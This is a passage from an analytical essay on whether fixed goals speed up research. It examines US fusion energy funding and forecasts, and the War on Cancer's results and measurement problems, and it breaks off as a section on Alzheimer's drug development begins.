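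AIP's *Details of PCAST Report on U.S. Fusion Energy Program* (1995) summarises a review by presidential advisers, who found that fusion power had grown 100-million-fold in twenty years. That is a doubling about every nine months, compared with about every two years for chip density. TFTR set the tokamak record for the triple product in 1996, and JET set the record for scientific gain in 1997. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) reports that the largest tokamaks had reached a gain of about 0.6.

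Both records still stood in Wurzel and Hsu's 2025 compilation, almost thirty years later. They belong to different machines because the triple product tracks gain only at temperatures between about 10 and 30 keV, and TFTR set its record above 40 keV. JET ran again with deuterium and tritium in 2021 and 2023 and produced 59 and then 69 megajoules, each the most fusion energy from a single experiment up to that time, but with a gain of only 0.33 and 0.37. Its operators were practising long pulses for a larger machine, not trying to beat the old gain, so the lower gain doesn't show that tokamaks got worse.

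The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was the first laboratory to get more energy from fusion than it put into the target. It fires lasers at a target that holds a small fuel capsule, and the capsule's surface blows off and drives the rest inward. On 5 December 2022 the fuel released 1.5 times the energy of the laser light. The ratio reached 4.13 in April 2025, and by then eight shots had exceeded 1. The lasers still draw far more electrical energy than the fuel releases. A power plant would need more efficient lasers, and would have to make, position and crush targets as often as 10 times a second.

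The Department of Energy pays for NIF mainly to help maintain American nuclear weapons. The first people to reach ignition, a milestone on the way to fusion power, were therefore working in a weapons program that wanted it for its own reasons.

The growth up to 1997 and the long plateau after it seem to fit the model of problem choice, which predicts quick success on some necessary parts and then a long wait for the rest. But the plateau began just as Congress cut the program's funding, so the cuts could have produced the same pattern.

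### Would more money have brought the plant sooner?

Stephen Dean, who ran the federal division for magnetic fusion systems in the 1970s and later led the advocacy group Fusion Power Associates, thinks fusion lacked money and political will. In his 2002 article he wrote that experts had certified fusion as ready for engineering development for more than twenty years, but "a weak-willed government has been unwilling to manage and fund the program".

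He could point to the government's own plan. In 1976 the Energy Research and Development Administration, which then ran the federal program, published a plan that tied the date of a demonstration plant to the yearly budget. On an aggressive path, with a series of test machines built on time, fusion electricity could be on the grid by 2000. In 1979 the Department of Energy priced two schedules for a House committee, in 1981 dollars:

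- A demonstration plant by 1995 would cost $12.1 billion in total, with spending of more than $1 billion a year at its height.
- A plant by 2000 would cost $11.9 billion, with a peak of $700 million a year.

The totals are almost the same, so the planners evidently thought they knew how much work remained and that a larger yearly budget would finish it sooner. Congress wrote the 2000 date into law in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980, but never appropriated the money.

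Congress gave magnetic fusion about $9.3 billion from 1981 to 2000, in 2000 dollars, according to Rowberg's table of yearly funding. The slower plan called for about $22 billion, adjusted at the rate of inflation implied by the same table, so the program received about 42 percent of what its planners had asked for. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, lists what it lost. The Compact Ignition Tokamak, meant to follow TFTR, never got beyond planning. Congress ordered the Department of Energy to shut TFTR down and, in 1998, to leave ITER, an international project to design a much larger tokamak. Dean thought that if the Compact Ignition Tokamak had gone ahead, magnetic fusion would probably have achieved ignition, a plasma that keeps itself hot, by 2004. He may be right, because tokamaks had improved largely by getting bigger and stronger, and the Americans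 stopped building bigger ones after TFTR.

Some of the history counts against him. In 1971 officials told Congress that they might demonstrate scientific feasibility by 1980 with enough money. Congress then voted more than they requested several times, and funding rose more than sixfold after inflation between 1972 and 1977. But the demonstration didn't happen by 1980, and TFTR's operators repeatedly postponed their attempt. By the 1990s Europe and Japan had larger programs than the United States and kept their big tokamaks running, but they didn't build a demonstration plant either. Their experience is weaker evidence against him than it looks, because they were also waiting for ITER, which stalled in the 1990s mostly for financial reasons.

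Forecasters have also kept moving the date:

| Forecast made in | By | Forecast | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Richard Post, a fusion physicist | Economically viable by 1990 | 19 |
| 1980 | Congress | Demonstration plant by 2000 | 20 |
| 1990 | A federal policy committee | Demonstration plant in 2025 | 35 |
| 2020 | A federal advisory committee | Technical basis for a pilot plant by the 2040s | 20 or more |
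| 2025 | Most companies in an industry survey | Commercially viable plant by 2035 | 10 |

Most of the government's dates assumed budgets that never came, so missing them doesn't prove that the physicists misjudged the science. Post's forecast and the companies' are about commercial plants, which are harder to build than demonstration ones. Even a fully funded plan could have failed, because its cost estimate depended on machines that nobody had yet built. ITER's projected cost has roughly doubled, from $10 billion to more than $20 billion. If the 1979 plan had overrun by the same proportion, full funding would have paid for only about half of it.

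More money would probably have helped least with the parts of a plant that were furthest from ready. In 1997 presidential advisers complained that the American budget left no room for significant work on *low-activation materials*, which resist becoming radioactive under neutron bombardment. Dean described the engineering side of the program in 2004 as "a skeleton of what it once was". Rowberg, writing for Congress, thought that once physicists had shown net gain, the engineering problems of a plant would probably be just as difficult as the science. Managers had put their limited funds into confinement, which was producing records, and delayed work on the materials and the blanket. Extra money might have solved those problems decades ago, or shown that they were harder than anyone thought, but nobody funded the experiments needed to find out. The best-supported claim is therefore narrower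 than Dean's. More money would probably have ended the plateau in gain, but it's unclear that it would have produced a plant by 2000.

### From energy program to science program and back

The American program has changed its purpose several times, which gives a rough test of whether a fixed goal helps or harms.

In the 1960s the U.S. government kept fusion in the division that contained its civilian basic research. The Atomic Energy Commission was pursuing five approaches, and Congress twice told it to choose among them. It refused, saying it was too early to tell which was most promising. Researchers developed much of the discipline of plasma physics in that period, but no machine came close to useful gain. The approach that won came from outside the United States.

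As oil prices rose in the 1970s, Congress began to treat fusion almost entirely as a source of energy. Funding peaked in 1977 at $815 million in 2000 dollars, and the program built the TFTR tokamak. As budgets shrank in the 1980s, managers protected the tokamak by cutting other magnetic approaches, although many scientists thought tokamaks would be too complex and expensive for a power plant. In the early 1990s some of those scientists rebelled, which slowed the tokamak effort and revived a few of the alternatives. The energy period produced the largest gains in performance but left the program with fewer approaches to fusion.

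Congress changed the fusion program's purpose again in 1996. Until then the Office of Fusion Energy had run what its strategic plan, quoted on Samuel Wurzel's website Fusion Energy Base, called a "goal-oriented, fusion development program". Congress wanted to balance the federal budget, and the tokamak looked too expensive with the technology of the time. According to Fusion Energy Base, Congress cut the program's budget by 32 percent between 1995 and 1996. (Rowberg gives 40 percent in his text but about a third in his table.) The office became Fusion Energy Sciences, and the program no longer had a target date for a power plant. In 1998 the office's funding moved from the energy account to the science account. The White House's budget examiner for fusion told researchers that he would judge their program by the standards of high-energy physics, chiefly scientific excellence.

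Goal-defined fields are rarely released from their goals, as American fusion research was in 1996. If a fixed goal had been the main obstacle, research should have done better after that. In 2001 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government, judged the quality of the science to be on a par with other leading areas of physical science. The committee also suggested that organising the program around scientific goals would bring practical power sooner, though Dean pointed out that it gave no argument for this. The program supported two medium-sized tokamaks, DIII-D in San Diego and Alcator C-Mod at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and built a new spherical one at Princeton. No American tokamak beat the old records for gain or the triple product. But the program's budget was cut by a third when its purpose changed, so the comparison can't separate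 the effect of the goal from that of the budget.

This period did produce something valuable at MIT, where in September 2016 one group pushed the Alcator C-Mod tokamak further than anyone had pushed a tokamak before. In *How the Alcator C-Mod tokamak blazed the CFS trail to fusion power*, Graziano (2026) credits that work with charting a path for Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), founded in 2018. Graziano was writing on the company's own blog, but the physics supports the connection, because CFS is relying on the same combination of small size and very strong magnetic field that Alcator C-Mod used.

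The bet depends on *high-temperature superconductors*, which Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, two IBM physicists working outside fusion, discovered in 1986. These materials carry current without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors, and some also keep working in much stronger magnetic fields. The pressure that a field can hold rises with the square of its strength, and at a fixed temperature the fusion power from each cubic metre rises with the square of the pressure. Doubling the field can therefore give sixteen times as much power from the same volume, so a machine can be much smaller and cheaper for a given output. Manufacturers took many years to make the material into tape suitable for large magnets, and the 1996 planners could not have bought such tape. In the terms of the problem-choice model, outsiders had made one of the necessary parts easier.

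CFS tackled the magnets first. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, reports that they were the main concern of the plasma physicists who reviewed the design. A large prototype worked in 2021, and the company raised $1.8 billion soon afterwards. It is now assembling SPARC, a compact tokamak in Massachusetts with a peak field of 12.2 tesla, designed to reach a gain of more than 10. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The 'Power Move'* (2026), the company's marketing chief said in January 2026 that SPARC was about 70 percent complete and would start in 2027. By the end of July the figure was about 80 percent, and Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* quotes the chief executive as having no update on the completion date. In late August Shankland still expected operations to begin "in coming months". All of these statements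 come from the company, but outsiders could examine the result of the 2021 magnet test.

If SPARC works, it will end the plateau in magnetic fusion, but it won't supply electricity. CFS plans to supply electricity in the early 2030s from a later machine, ARC, in Virginia. Private investors are now paying for much of this stage. A trade association counted nearly $9 billion of private investment between 2021 and 2025, and a European agency estimated about $15 billion for 2020 to 2025. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) says it has raised $4 billion, about 30 percent of all the capital the industry has raised. The federal program's $790 million for 2025 was less than the 1977 peak even before allowing for inflation since 2000.

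The US government has also moved back towards the goal. On 20 November 2025 the Department of Energy announced a separate Office of Fusion, outside the Office of Science. The 1996 plan had foreseen a return to energy development once the path looked affordable and the product attractive enough, but it is uncertain whether the new office marks that return. In February 2026 the Congressional Research Service couldn't determine whether the office would take over all the work of Fusion Energy Sciences.

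### Why coupled designs improve slowly

Fusion machines may also improve slowly because their parts depend closely on each other. James McNerney, Doyne Farmer and colleagues modelled this effect in *Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2011). In the simplest version, an engineer changes one component at random, which gives new random costs to that component and *d* − 1 others. The engineer keeps the change only if the total cost of those *d* components falls.

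Once costs are low, a random change rarely helps, because all *d* new costs have to come out low together. The chance of this is proportional to the *d*th power of the current cost, so each time the cost halves, the next improvement takes 2*ᵈ* times as many attempts to find, on average. The cost therefore falls in proportion to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/*d*.

| Components affected by each change (*d*) | Fall in cost each time total attempts double | Total attempts needed to halve the cost |
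|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 2 times as many |
| 3 | 21 percent | 8 times as many |
| 10 | 7 percent | 1,024 times as many |

Economists call the fall in cost with each doubling of production a *learning rate*. Nobody can measure one for fusion power because nobody has built a fusion power plant. Forecasts have to use learning rates from other technologies, and the model gives a reason to choose complicated technologies built on site in small numbers rather than solar panels.

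ITER shows how much trouble one component can cause. The European Union, the United States, China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea are building the reactor in southern France. Leak tests in late 2021 found cracks in a thermal shield, according to the Turkish newspaper report *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (Sözcü). Stress from bending and welding had combined with chlorine left over from silver-plating to open cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep. Managers decided to replace about 23 kilometres of cooling pipe, and workers had to lift an installed section of the reactor back out of the pit. The parts fit so tightly that workers had less than 5 centimetres of clearance on each side when they set the seventh of nine sections in place on 25 and 26 November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

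ITER's assembly has recently gone well. Workers installed the sixth section almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), and the last European section of the vacuum vessel has arrived, according to its *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). The final two sections should be in place by the middle of 2027. But the managers now expect the first experiments in 2034, rather than by 2020 as originally scheduled, and full operation with a burning plasma in 2039. ITER won't produce electricity even if everything works.

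Smaller machines have the same weakness. In 2016 the upgraded spherical tokamak at Princeton ran for ten weeks before one of the coils that shape its plasma failed. Repairs have kept it out of use for about a decade, and early in 2026 the laboratory's director hoped to restart it that summer. In the meantime the laboratory has been unable to run the machine and find out what else is wrong.

These cases don't prove that coupling is the main cause of the delays. ITER's partners also had to agree on who would make each part, and the Princeton repairs had to compete for a limited budget. In the model, engineers make changes at random, while real engineers use theory and simulations to avoid many bad changes.

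Engineers can also reduce the coupling by testing parts separately. CFS showed that its magnets worked before it built a tokamak around them, and by August 2026 it had tested 13 of the large coils that SPARC needs. The blanket is harder to test separately because it has to absorb neutrons, breed tritium, carry away heat and shield the magnets in the narrow space between the magnets and the plasma. A thicker blanket breeds more tritium and protects the magnets better, but it pushes them further from the plasma, which weakens the field that holds the plasma in place.

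## Has the War on Cancer been slow?

Twenty years after the United States began to fund fusion, it adopted another goal that scientists did not yet know how to reach. President Richard Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971, and the effort that followed became known as the War on Cancer. No power plant has ever run on fusion, but the War on Cancer is harder to judge because its results differ between cancers. Doctors now cure most children with leukaemia, a cancer of the blood, but most patients with pancreatic cancer still die of it.

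### What the backers promised

The campaign's best-known leaders were Mary Lasker, a New York philanthropist, and Sidney Farber, a Boston pathologist who had treated children with leukaemia. In December 1969 their allies told Nixon in full-page newspaper advertisements that he could cure cancer. They argued that the country lacked only the will, the money and the kind of planning that had put men on the Moon. In 1970 the House of Representatives called for the conquest of cancer by 1976, the country's two-hundredth birthday. Nixon also invoked the Moon landings when he asked Congress for an extra $100 million in January 1971.

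The budget of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the NIH, rose from about $230 million in 1971 to more than $800 million in 1977, much faster than inflation.

Many biologists thought the comparison with the Moon landing was wrong. Sol Spiegelman, a molecular biologist at Columbia University, said that an all-out effort at that time would be like trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. He was right about the state of the science. In 1971 nobody had identified a human gene whose damage causes cancer, and the first was found in 1982. Bush had argued that a fixed goal helps once the basic understanding exists, and for most cancers it did not exist yet. But the NCI spent much of its new money on basic biology, so the Act helped to fill this gap.

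### One name for many diseases

"Cancer" is the name of a group of diseases in which abnormal cells grow and spread out of control. They start in different tissues, carry different genetic damage and respond to different drugs. The American Cancer Society's *Cancer Facts & Figures 2026* (2026) gives estimates for the current year that show how much they differ:

| Cancer | New US cases, 2026 | US deaths, 2026 | Deaths per 100 new cases |
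|---|---|---|---|
| Testis | 9,810 | 630 | 6 |
| Prostate | 333,830 | 36,320 | 11 |
| Hodgkin lymphoma | 8,920 | 1,100 | 12 |
| Chronic myeloid leukaemia | 9,650 | 1,170 | 12 |
| Breast | 324,580 | 42,670 | 13 |
| Acute lymphocytic leukaemia | 6,250 | 1,600 | 26 |
| Colon and rectum | 158,850 | 55,230 | 35 |
| Lung | 229,410 | 124,990 | 54 |
| Pancreas | 67,530 | 52,740 | 78 |

The last column is only a rough guide to how deadly each disease is, because most people who die in 2026 fell ill in earlier years.

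This variety gave cancer researchers a freedom that fusion researchers lack. Someone who made no progress on pancreatic cancer could switch to leukaemia, and curing it would still count as a victory in the War on Cancer. In the problem-choice model, the field had a list of problems and could start with the easier ones, which is roughly what happened. Hodgkin lymphoma, testicular cancer and acute lymphocytic leukaemia in children were among the first cancers that doctors learned to cure with drugs after the disease had spread.

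Those early successes hardly affected the national figures, because testicular cancer, Hodgkin lymphoma and the two leukaemias in the table together make up fewer than 2 in 100 new cases. Lung, colorectal, breast and prostate cancer cause 41 percent of cancer deaths. A field can therefore make progress on individual problems for decades while total deaths stay much the same, and an observer who looks only at the total will think it has failed.

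### Fewer deaths, after a long wait

The usual overall measure is the *age-adjusted death rate*, the number of people per 100,000 who would die of cancer each year if the population's mix of ages never changed. Without this adjustment, an ageing population could look like a medical failure. In the United States the rate rose for most of the twentieth century, peaked in 1991, and by 2023 had fallen 34 percent from that peak.

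Fifteen years into the war, the cancer death rate had not fallen. In *Progress Against Cancer?*, Bailar and Smith (1986) examined the years 1950 to 1982, using the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined as the best single measure. By that measure, they wrote, "we are losing the war against cancer". They called some 35 years of work aimed mainly at better treatment "a qualified failure" and urged the country to move research money towards prevention. In *Cancer Undefeated*, Bailar and Gornik (1997) found that the death rate in 1994 was still 6 percent higher than in 1970. It had dropped by 1 percent since 1991, but they gave most of the credit to less smoking and earlier detection, and thought the effect of new treatments on deaths had been "largely disappointing".

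Bailar and his co-authors chose a sound measure. The American Cancer Society, which has reason to emphasise progress, also calls death rates the best guide to it, because changes in how doctors look for cancer affect them less. But death rates change slowly, and smoking strongly affects them. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts to smoke, so the death rates of the 1980s reflected smoking in the 1940s and 1950s. Lung cancer accounted for practically all of the rise in the cancer death rate between 1975 and 1990. Bailar and Smith were right that treatment had not cut deaths much overall, but the rise they reported was not evidence that laboratory research was failing.

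*Are We Finally Winning the War on Cancer?* (2008), by the economist David Cutler, estimates that the age-adjusted cancer death rate rose 8 percent between 1971 and 1990 and fell 13 percent between 1990 and 2004. Combining the 8 percent rise with the 34 percent drop from 1991 to 2023 gives 1.08 × 0.66 = 0.71, so an American of a given age was about 29 percent less likely to die of cancer in 2023 than in 1971, the year of the Act. The campaigners had promised far more than that within five years.

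Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Cancer statistics, 2026* that the decline in the cancer death rate has prevented 4.8 million deaths. They took the death rate at each age in the peak year (1990 for men, 1991 for women), applied it to the population of every later year, and subtracted the deaths that actually occurred. Smoking had pushed the rate up to that peak, so part of the 4.8 million comes from reversing that earlier increase.

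The rate of improvement also varies by cancer and by decade. According to *Trends in Mortality Associated With Ischemic Heart Disease and Screenable Cancers*, lung cancer deaths among American men fell by 2.3 percent a year between 1999 and 2011, and by 4.4 percent a year between 2012 and 2024. For colorectal cancer, the yearly decline slowed from 2.7 to 1.2 percent. The decline in deaths from ischaemic heart disease, which is caused by blocked arteries, slowed from 4.4 to 2 percent a year. Heart disease is a common example of what medicine can do when it understands a disease, but men's lung cancer deaths have fallen more than twice as fast for over a decade.

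### Why survival figures look better

News reports more often quote the five-year survival rate, which has risen from 49 percent for people diagnosed with cancer in the mid-1970s to 70 percent for those diagnosed between 2015 and 2021. This is a relative rate. If 60 of 100 patients are alive after five years, and 80 of 100 similar people in the general population are, relative survival is 60 ÷ 80, or 75 percent. This adjusts for deaths from other causes, but three distortions remain.

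- *Lead time.* Suppose a tumour will kill a man at 70 whatever his doctors do. If they find it when he is 67, he dies within five years. If a test finds it when he is 64, he counts as a five-year survivor, although he lives no longer.
- *Overdiagnosis.* Suppose 40 of 100 patients survive. A new test then finds another 100 people with tumours that would never have harmed them. Now 140 of 200 survive, and the rate has gone from 40 to 70 percent without saving anyone.
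- *Stage migration.* Suppose 5 of 10 patients survive when the cancer has spread only nearby, and 1 of 10 when it has spread to distant organs. A better scan shows that four patients in the milder group, one of whom will survive, belong in the worse one. Survival rises from 50 to 67 percent in the milder group and from 10 to 14 percent in the worse one, with the same six survivors as before.

Large-scale overdiagnosis has probably happened at least once. In the early 1990s doctors began widely testing men for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that can signal prostate cancer. Siegel and colleagues attribute a spike in men's cancer cases in those years to symptomless tumours that the test found.

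Even so, part of the improvement in survival must be real. Between the mid-1990s and 2015–2021, five-year survival rose from 32 to 62 percent for myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Among patients whose cancer had spread to distant organs, it also rose from 16 to 35 percent for melanoma and from 2 to 10 percent for lung cancer. Screening can't explain much of this, because few of these patients were diagnosed through screening. Stage migration might explain some of the gains in advanced disease, but it could hardly have doubled survival.

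### Smoking, screening and treatment

Working out what caused the fall in deaths requires a model of what would have happened otherwise. Goddard, Feuer and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts*, simulated this for five cancers between 1975 and 2020:

| Cancer | Deaths averted | By prevention or screening | By better treatment |
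|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | 3.39 million | 0.06 million |
| Breast | 1.03 million | 0.26 million | 0.77 million |
| Colon and rectum | 0.94 million | 0.74 million | 0.20 million |
| Prostate | 0.36 million | 0.20 million | 0.16 million |
| Cervix | 0.16 million | 0.16 million | none |
| **Total** | **5.94 million** | **4.75 million** | **1.19 million** |

The total covers only five cancers but is larger than Siegel and colleagues' 4.8 million because it starts in 1975 and compares the record with a simulated world in which people kept smoking as before. Treatment accounts for a fifth of it. Treatment's share across all cancers is probably somewhat higher, since the five exclude leukaemia, lymphoma and myeloma, where nearly all the progress came from drugs. Cutler, using different methods and an earlier period, also ranked treatment third, behind screening and changes in behaviour.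 For recent years, CancerNetwork's *Report Finds Seventy Percent 5 Year Survival Rate for All Cancers Combined* attributes 174,000 fewer deaths from 2010 to 2019 to better survival within each stage. That is about 17,000 a year in a country where cancer kills some 600,000 people annually.

Less smoking therefore accounts for more than half of the lives saved in the table, and it was not the approach that Lasker and Farber promoted. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42 percent in 1964 to 11 percent in 2023. Epidemiologists had established the link with lung cancer in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General warned the public in 1964, seven years before the Act. The NCI later paid for anti-smoking programs, but scientists had finished the essential research before the War on Cancer began.

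Supporters of publicly funded research argue that treatment trials are good value. In an editorial also titled *Cancer statistics, 2026*, Lara and Hershman (2026) cite an estimate that the NCI's national network of trials has added 14.2 million years of life since 1980, at a federal cost of $326 per year gained. That implies total federal spending of about $4.6 billion. The estimate leaves out what drug companies and hospitals spent on the same treatments, so although it is good evidence that the trials were worth running, it is weak evidence about the cost of progress against cancer as a whole.

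### Has cancer research become less productive?

Bloom and colleagues, whose study appeared in its final form in the American Economic Review in 2020, tried to put a number on that larger question. Their measure of progress was the years of life that a fall in cancer deaths adds. Suppose people face a constant yearly risk δ₁ of dying from cancer and δ₂ of dying from anything else. Their life expectancy is then 1 ÷ (δ₁ + δ₂), and a small fall in δ₁ adds:

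years saved per person = share of deaths due to cancer × life expectancy × percentage fall in cancer risk

In round figures, if cancer causes a quarter of deaths, people have 20 years left on average, and the risk of dying from cancer falls by 2 percent, each person gains an average of 0.25 × 20 × 0.02 = 0.1 years. That is 100 years for every 1,000 people.

They estimated the risk of death by taking the negative logarithm of the five-year survival rate among patients aged 50 and over. A survival rate of 50 percent gives a risk of 0.69, and a rate of 60 percent gives 0.51, which is 26 percent lower. To measure research effort, they counted papers in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of medical research. One count included every paper on cancer, and the other included only those tagged as clinical trials. They defined research productivity as years of life saved per paper.

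| 1975–2006 | Growth in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers, all publications | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| All cancers, trials only | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, all publications | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold |
| Breast cancer, trials only | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |

The two rows for all cancers describe the same progress. Dividing 3.5 by 1.2, or 14.1 by 4.8, shows that researchers were saving nearly three times as many years of life annually in 2006 as in 1975. Productivity fell only because the number of papers grew even faster. For breast cancer, the annual gain itself shrank by about a quarter.

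Productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then declined. In 1985, each trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, compared with just over one in 2006.

The shape of that curve is a reason for caution, because it runs opposite to the death records. Years saved peaked at more than 100 per 1,000 people around 1990, when the national cancer death rate was at its worst, and had fallen to about 60 in the 2000s, when the death rate was dropping. The most likely explanation is that the curve relies on survival rates, which can rise because doctors find more harmless tumours, as they did when PSA testing spread. Survival rates also leave out people who never got cancer because they gave up smoking. For heart disease, Bloom and colleagues instead used the death rate among everyone aged 55 to 64, whether or not they had the disease, reasoning that much of the improvement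 came from people not falling ill. Prevention also accounts for much of the improvement in lung cancer.

Other critics questioned how the study defines an idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, note that it measures progress in computer chips and crops by percentage growth but progress in medicine by years of life added. They argue that each extra year should take more ideas than the last, since the risk of dying climbs steeply with age. They calculate that if life expectancy grows with the logarithm of the number of ideas, medical research productivity rose 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006. Their choice of curve is no better established than the original one. But the decline measured by publications was also only 1.2-fold, so an arbitrary choice of curve determines whether productivity appears to have risen or fallen slightly.

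A more basic problem with the count of trials is that PubMed's tag for clinical trials is inaccurate. Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2025) found in *Counting Clinical Trials* that it also covers many papers that merely discuss trials, such as literature reviews, and misses some real ones. Tagging also changed over time. PubMed put the plain "clinical trial" tag on 19,937 records for 2005 and on 7,518 for 2006, apparently because its staff had moved to more specific tags.

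To count trials more accurately, they labelled about 3,000 papers by hand, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to label 64,000 more from their abstracts, and trained smaller language models on those labels. The resulting system made 27 mistakes in a test on 993 papers. Among the 1.8 million candidate papers from 2010 to 2022, it identified about 152,000 trials of drugs in people. The number of trials published each year stayed about the same, while the number of other papers that cite trials grew sharply. They conclude that the rise in trials that Bloom and colleagues reported is largely a classification error, and that nobody has shown a fall in the productivity of drug research since 2010.

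The two data sets don't overlap, so this does not directly refute the 4.8-fold figure. Bloom and colleagues' cancer figures stop in 2006, and Durvasula and colleagues' data start in 2010, when most medical journals already required a standard format for reporting trials. Durvasula and colleagues also count trials for all diseases, and cancer trials might have multiplied while others declined. But the 4.8-fold fall depends on a tag that has proved unreliable, so it deserves little weight until somebody recounts the earlier trials.

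The 1.2-fold fall is better supported, but it is so small that research productivity would take 116 years to halve at that pace. Even this may overstate the decline if the number of papers has grown faster than the amount of research, as the large number of review articles suggests. The 8.2-fold fall for breast cancer is harder to attribute to errors in counting papers, because those errors would have to be very large. The evidence supports a decline of uncertain size in survival gains per paper from the late 1980s, but it doesn't show that cancer research as a whole became much less productive after 1971.

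### The hunt for a human cancer virus

One program in the War on Cancer had a much more specific aim than the war as a whole. In 1964, with $10 million from Congress, the NCI began to look for viruses that cause human leukaemia, so that it could make a vaccine against them. In 1968 it widened the search into the Special Virus Cancer Program, which the Act later helped to expand. Peyton Rous had shown in 1911 that a virus can cause tumours in chickens, and others had since found leukaemia viruses in mice. The NCI's planners drew up flow charts like those for a weapons project, running from finding a virus to testing a vaccine, and paid laboratories by contract to carry out the steps.

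The program didn't find the human cancer virus it was looking for. Several announcements of such viruses turned out to be mistaken, including work by Spiegelman, who had joined the search despite his warning about Newton. In 1974 a committee under the geneticist Norton Zinder criticised the program for awarding contracts within a small circle without proper outside review. By about 1980 the NCI had wound it down as a separate effort, without having produced a leukaemia vaccine.

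The program had been looking for a cause of cancer that came from outside the body, but the research it supported was still important, because its grantees found one that people are born with. The animal viruses it concentrated on were *retroviruses*, which carry their genes as RNA. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently discovered the enzyme that lets these viruses copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues, partly funded by the program, looked for the cancer-causing gene of Rous's virus in the DNA of healthy birds and found a close relative of it. The virus had picked up a normal gene from its host and altered it. Genes of this kind cause cancer when something damages them or switches them on too strongly, and are called *oncogenes*.

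The work also helped scientists find the cause of AIDS, a disease unknown when the program began. In 1980 Robert Gallo's laboratory at the NCI reported the first human retrovirus, which causes a rare adult leukaemia. When AIDS appeared soon afterwards, virologists already had a test for the retroviral enzyme and a way to grow the infected cells, and they identified HIV in 1983 and 1984.

Viruses cause some common human cancers, but mostly not the virus families that received most of the planners' funding. Baruch Blumberg discovered the hepatitis B virus, a major cause of liver cancer, while studying inherited differences in blood proteins. Harald zur Hausen, working in Germany, found the human papillomaviruses that cause cervical cancer. Vaccines now exist against both, so the planners were right that vaccines could prevent some cancers.

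The program's share of the credit is uncertain. Temin had suspected since the early 1960s that Rous's virus made DNA copies of itself, and ordinary grants might have paid for much of the rest. But the program spent heavily on a small specialty, and its contractors supplied purified viruses to laboratories that could not have produced their own. The program's flow chart ended in a vaccine and did not include oncogenes, so their discovery did not advance its stated aim. The discovery still mattered a great deal to the wider war on cancer, because researchers then knew which genes to look for in human tumours.

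### Narrow targets that worked, and one that didn't

Chronic myeloid leukaemia is the clearest case of that knowledge leading to a treatment. In 1960 Peter Nowell and David Hungerford, in Philadelphia, noticed an abnormally small chromosome in the cancerous cells of patients with the disease. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that it formed when two chromosomes swapped pieces. During the 1980s several groups found that the swap joins two genes, one of which, ABL, virologists already knew from a retrovirus that gives mice leukaemia. The fused gene makes an enzyme that never switches off, so the cell keeps dividing. Chemists at the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy, later part of Novartis, made imatinib, a drug that blocks the enzyme, and the oncologist Brian Druker began testing it in patients in 1998. In the first trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients on the higher doses. The US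 Food and Drug Administration approved imatinib in May 2001.

Imatinib, a pill for chronic myeloid leukemia, was approved 41 years after the discovery of the abnormal chromosome that causes the disease, but only three years after the first patient took it. Once researchers knew that one faulty enzyme drives the disease, they had a target that a single drug could block, and blood tests showed within weeks whether the drug was working.

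Childhood leukaemia shows that reaching a narrow target doesn't always require such understanding. In 1948 Farber reported that a drug that interferes with folic acid, a vitamin that dividing cells need, had brought temporary improvement to 10 of 16 children with acute leukaemia. Other doctors found more drugs that worked for a while, and in the 1960s they gave several at once so that cells resistant to one would die from another. Donald Pinkel's group at St. Jude hospital in Memphis added treatment of the brain and spinal cord, where some leukaemia cells had survived the drugs. By the early 1970s about half of the children in its studies were being cured, and today about nine in ten American children with acute lymphocytic leukaemia survive. The doctors made this progress by trial and error, without knowing which genes were at fault, but they were working on one disease and could sample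 blood and bone marrow at any time. Much of the success came before the Act, and the Act's backers used it as evidence that cures for other cancers would soon follow.

Five-year survival for pancreatic cancer has risen only from about 3 percent in the mid-1970s to about 13 percent, a smaller gain than for leukaemia. The pancreas lies deep in the abdomen, the tumour causes few symptoms until it has spread, and there is no good screening test for the general population. Repeated sampling, which guided leukaemia treatment from week to week, is difficult and risky in the pancreas.

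Yet the main obstacle was turning knowledge of the genes into treatments. In 1988 researchers reported that most pancreatic tumours carry a mutation in a gene called KRAS, and later work put the figure above 90 percent. In principle, KRAS was as promising a target as the fused gene in chronic myeloid leukaemia. But the KRAS protein has a smooth surface with no obvious pocket for a drug to fit into, and for some thirty years chemists could not make a drug that worked. Pancreatic tumours also usually carry damage to several other important genes, so blocking KRAS may not be enough. The first drug against a mutant KRAS reached the market in 2021, for lung cancer. It acts on a form of the mutation found in only 1 to 2 percent of pancreatic tumours, and companies have since begun trials of drugs against the more common forms.

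## Why did Alzheimer's drug development fail for so long?

For about thirty years, pancreatic cancer researchers knew their target but could not make a drug that attacked it. Alzheimer's researchers also chose a target early, and after two decades of failures they made drugs that cleared most of it from patients' brains. Those patients still declined about three-quarters as fast as people who took a placebo.

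### The amyloid hypothesis

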